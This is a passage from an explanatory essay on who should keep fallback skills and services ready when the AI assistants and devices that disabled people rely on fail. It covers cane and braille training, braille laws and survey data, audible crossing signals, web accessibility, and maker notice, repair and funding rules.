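No one else can practice cane technique for a cane user, but she can't train an instructor, repair an implant processor whose maker no longer sells parts, or install an audible signal at a crossing. Several parties therefore have to help keep a fallback ready, and they disagree about how much of the work disabled people should do.

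### The argument for keeping old skills

One view is that disabled people should keep these skills because failure puts them at greater risk. A driver can read the road signs if the GPS stops, but a blind pedestrian may be standing beside traffic when the assistant stops. In *Striking the Technology Balance*, Altman (2025) draws on 36 years of teaching cane travel to point out that blind people lived and worked independently before these devices existed.

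Altman describes a student who secretly used GPS when she had to find her own way back to the training center. She walked back and forth for more than half an hour looking for a bus shelter. She came within 20 feet of it several times, but the phone kept telling her she had gone too far. Once she stopped relying on the phone and walked farther west, she found the shelter in a few minutes. Altman also worries about students turning to their phones for every answer. Students planning a route get stuck when they can't find the details online, and it doesn't occur to them to call the business and ask for directions.

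The World Blind Union and ICEVI, an international council on the education of blind people, make a similar case for braille. ICEVI's *Global Declaration on Braille Literacy in Education* (2026) says speech and audiobooks can supplement braille but not replace it. It asks governments to guarantee trained teachers and never to refuse a child braille for lack of resources, which means the state would pay to preserve the skill.

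### The argument against making it the user's job

The opposing view is that disabled people should not have to maintain skills that everyone else may drop. Tang and colleagues draw on crip theory, a field of disability scholarship that rejects the idea of one normal way for people to function. They use "crip labor" for the extra and often hidden work that disabled people do in a world designed for others, such as correcting an AI's mistakes. A duty to keep practicing would add to that work. It could also give companies less reason to prevent failures, because their users would always be prepared for them.

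Tang and colleagues treat what blind people learn through touch and sound as knowledge that sighted designers lack. Many navigation systems, for example, steer people through the widest open space, although blind travelers use objects along the way to work out where they are. The paper is not about skill loss, but on its view cane travel is expertise worth passing on even if no assistant ever fails.

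Disabled people face worse consequences when a tool fails, which is a good reason to offer them excellent training but doesn't justify making them complete it before they can have a useful tool. The comparison with drivers overlooks the road signs that governments put up and maintain, which are part of the reason drivers can get by after forgetting how to read a map. Blind pedestrians have far fewer public fallbacks of this kind.

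### Training before the tool or alongside it

Altman wants students to become proficient in the older skill before they get its digital equivalent. They would learn braille before using a digital recorder for notes, and street crossing before using Oko, an app that announces the walk signal. He argues that beginners tend to prefer whatever is easiest, and can't make an informed choice until they know what the alternative can do. Most guide dog schools already require some skill with a cane.

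His evidence is teaching experience, and he doesn't compare students who learned in a different order. In the German experiment with an AI tutor, making students work alone first did not help them learn more. A strict order may also be impractical. Curtis Chong, whom Altman quotes, says training centers are starting technology lessons with the iPhone because students may need one to unlock their apartment or pay for laundry. The National Federation of the Blind (2026) says mobility instructors and teachers of blind students are scarce and unevenly spread across the states. Someone who has just gone blind may wait a long time for lessons and should be able to use an assistant in the meantime.

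A reasonable compromise is to provide the assistant immediately but switch it off during lessons, as Altman does with GPS. After training, a user could make one familiar trip a month without it. That takes little time, and Tatel's analysis suggests that occasional practice protects accuracy.

Users can also write a short backup plan, which might list whom to call, where the spare battery is and how to get help without an internet connection. A friend of Altman's was giving a conference talk from an electronic braille notetaker when it began skipping lines and then stopped working. She had no paper copy and had to finish without notes. People with implants could keep a record of the model and which medical scans are safe, since one Argus II user could not get that information after Second Sight collapsed.

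### Did braille laws work?

Braille laws are a useful test of whether governments can preserve a skill when easier tools are available. In the 1980s, teachers and advocates saw the number of registered braille readers falling and began to press for laws. *Laws of Minnesota 1987, Chapter 247* required school districts to offer blind pupils braille lessons. By late 1989, Louisiana had a law too, and South Carolina required its vision teachers to know braille, according to Education Week (1989). The National Federation of the Blind's *State Braille Literacy Bills* lists laws in 34 states and Puerto Rico. At least 28 of those states had acted by the end of 1996.

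Congress strengthened the national rule in 1997. The team that plans a blind child's education must now provide braille unless it finds, after an evaluation, that braille is not appropriate, according to the Federal Register (2000). The evaluation must also consider the child's future needs, which matters if the child's sight is getting worse. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *2025 Minnesota Statutes* (2025), a team that decides against braille must specify its evidence.

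Braille proficiency in the survey by McDonnall and colleagues roughly follows this timeline. The youngest adults, aged 21 to 30, were the most proficient and had nearly all their schooling after the 1997 change. Fewer than half of those aged 41 to 50 were proficient, and most of that group had left school by 1997. People in their thirties, who were in school during the change, fell in between.

But people aged 61 or over, who went to school before any of these laws, were more often proficient than people in their forties and fifties. Perhaps schools taught more braille before the decline that the laws were meant to reverse, or perhaps braille readers are more likely to still be working at that age. After adjustment for other factors, the oldest group's odds of proficiency were 0.38 times those of the youngest group, with a confidence interval from 0.13 to 1.16, so these two groups may not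 differ at all.

Electronic braille displays also spread while the youngest group was in school, and the survey can't separate their effect from that of the laws. A better test would compare states that passed their laws in different years, since displays presumably reached them all at about the same time. If the laws worked, people from states that acted early should have become better braille readers sooner than people of the same age elsewhere.

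The laws probably helped, because they changed what schools had to offer, but nobody knows how much. They also have to be enforced. According to an article published by the American Action Fund for Blind Children and Adults, the federal law is clear but its application is not. In 2026 a school district in Minnesota, one of the first states to act, told an 11-year-old braille reader named Silas that he saw too well to keep receiving braille materials. The National Federation of the Blind brought a formal complaint, and the district quickly settled (Riccobono, 2026, *2026 Presidential Report*). Silas's parents are both blind and longtime members of the federation, and few families have that kind of help.

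In June 2026 the Trump administration announced that it would move the office that supervises special education to the health department. Officials told advocates that the health department would not take over the special-education law itself, but this did not reassure them, according to NPR's *In private call, Education Dept. tried, but failed, to reassure disability advocates* (2026).

### Public fallbacks that need no AI

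A skill can become less useful even if people keep practicing it. Blind people learn to judge when to cross by listening to traffic, but the National Federation of the Blind warns that this is getting less reliable in some places as cars become quieter and junctions more complex. Cities can help by installing signals that speak or vibrate when it is time to walk, which work even if a pedestrian's phone battery is flat. Federal guidelines generally call for these signals when a city installs or alters pedestrian signals, but as of July 2026 the Justice Department had not made those guidelines enforceable under disability law.

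Accessible websites reduce the need for a fallback. Gullo (2026), in *AI Is Breaking the Web Faster Than It's Fixing It*, imagines a blind person whose screen reader announces only "button, button, button" on a form. The person photographs the screen and asks Be My AI what each box is for, which works only while the AI is available. Eggert, in *Band-aid accessibility*, supports disabled people who use AI to build their own accessible versions of apps. But he fears that companies will neglect accessibility if they expect users to fix it themselves, and he calls the burden on users a "disability tax".

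Automated checks found accessibility failures on 95.9% of the million most popular home pages in 2024, 94.8% in 2025 and 95.9% in 2026. Gullo and the federation both connect the latest rise with AI-written code. The link is plausible because AI models learn from existing websites, but a one-year rise of 1.1 points is weak evidence for it. The federation wants AI coding tools to produce accessible code by default. In its *Recommendations*, the American Foundation for the Blind similarly asks organizations to make documents accessible before publishing them, so that readers don't have to repair them with their own AI.

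Regulation has slowed, however. A US rule requiring state and local governments to make their websites and apps accessible was due to apply to larger ones from April 24, 2026, but the Justice Department postponed it four days before that date. The National Federation of the Blind has sued over the delay.

Governments can also guarantee access to human help. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 requires telephone companies to provide relay services, in which an operator or interpreter passes on what a deaf caller and a hearing caller say to each other. Phone companies contribute to a national fund for these services. A similar fund could pay trained agents to assist blind callers by video, as an alternative to volunteers. To be a real backup, the service would need different suppliers from the main AI assistants.

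### What makers should have to do

Makers alone know in advance that support will end, so they should at least give notice. European Union Regulation 2024/1860, which amends the EU's medical device rules, requires manufacturers to give at least six months' notice before interrupting or stopping the supply of a device if serious harm to patients is foreseeable. The notice goes to authorities, suppliers and health professionals, not directly to patients. Because the rule concerns supply, it may not cover a company that stops repairing old devices while still selling new ones. A narrower US notice requirement from 2020 covers shortages during or ahead of a public health emergency.

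Repair laws are also patchy. A 2022 Colorado law requires manufacturers of powered wheelchairs to supply parts, tools, software and manuals to owners and independent repairers. The European Union's 2024 repair directive covers phones and tablets, on which many assistants run, but its original list of products does not include cochlear implants or camera glasses. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require security updates for software, usually for at least five years, but these won't keep an app useful if the company that runs its AI model withdraws the model.

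None of these laws requires a company to set aside money to support its users if it goes bankrupt. An independent body could hold such a reserve, along with the software code and repair manuals, and release them when support ends. Code without money would not be enough, as Soundscape's successors have found.

Ordinary software needs a different rule. In November 2024, Meta closed a simple version of the Facebook website that worked well with screen readers, and the National Federation of the Blind says the alternatives have not adequately replaced it. The federation has asked Microsoft to keep offering the old version of its Outlook email program until the new one is at least as good for blind users. That would be a sensible general standard, except for old software that the company can't keep secure.

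### Who would pay

| Measure | Who would act | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Cane, braille or sign language lessons | Schools and state agencies | Taxpayers |
| Practice after training | The user | The user, in time |
| Audible crossing signals | Cities and states | Taxpayers |
| Trained human help by phone or video | A public relay service | Phone and internet customers |
| Notice, parts and repairs | The maker | Buyers and insurers, through prices |
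| Support after a maker collapses | An independent fund | Buyers and insurers, through a small charge |

The most obvious gap is in training for older people. Riccobono says the main US program for older blind people has had flat funding for more than a decade and provides about $6.38 a year for each eligible person, less than the price of a white cane. If ten lessons cost $1,000, that money would train about one eligible person in 157 each year. The federation and a partner charity give away canes and tools for writing braille, but stress that people also need someone to teach them. McDonnall and colleagues suggest that agencies lend braille displays so people can try them before buying.

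A reserve for failed companies would cost little per user for popular products and much more for rare ones. If basic support for a discontinued device cost $450,000 a year, that would be $45 each for 10,000 users, but nearly $1,300 each for 350 users, about as many as received the Argus II. A single fund for all makers would spread the cost. Successful companies would object to paying for their competitors' failures, but banks already do this through deposit insurance.
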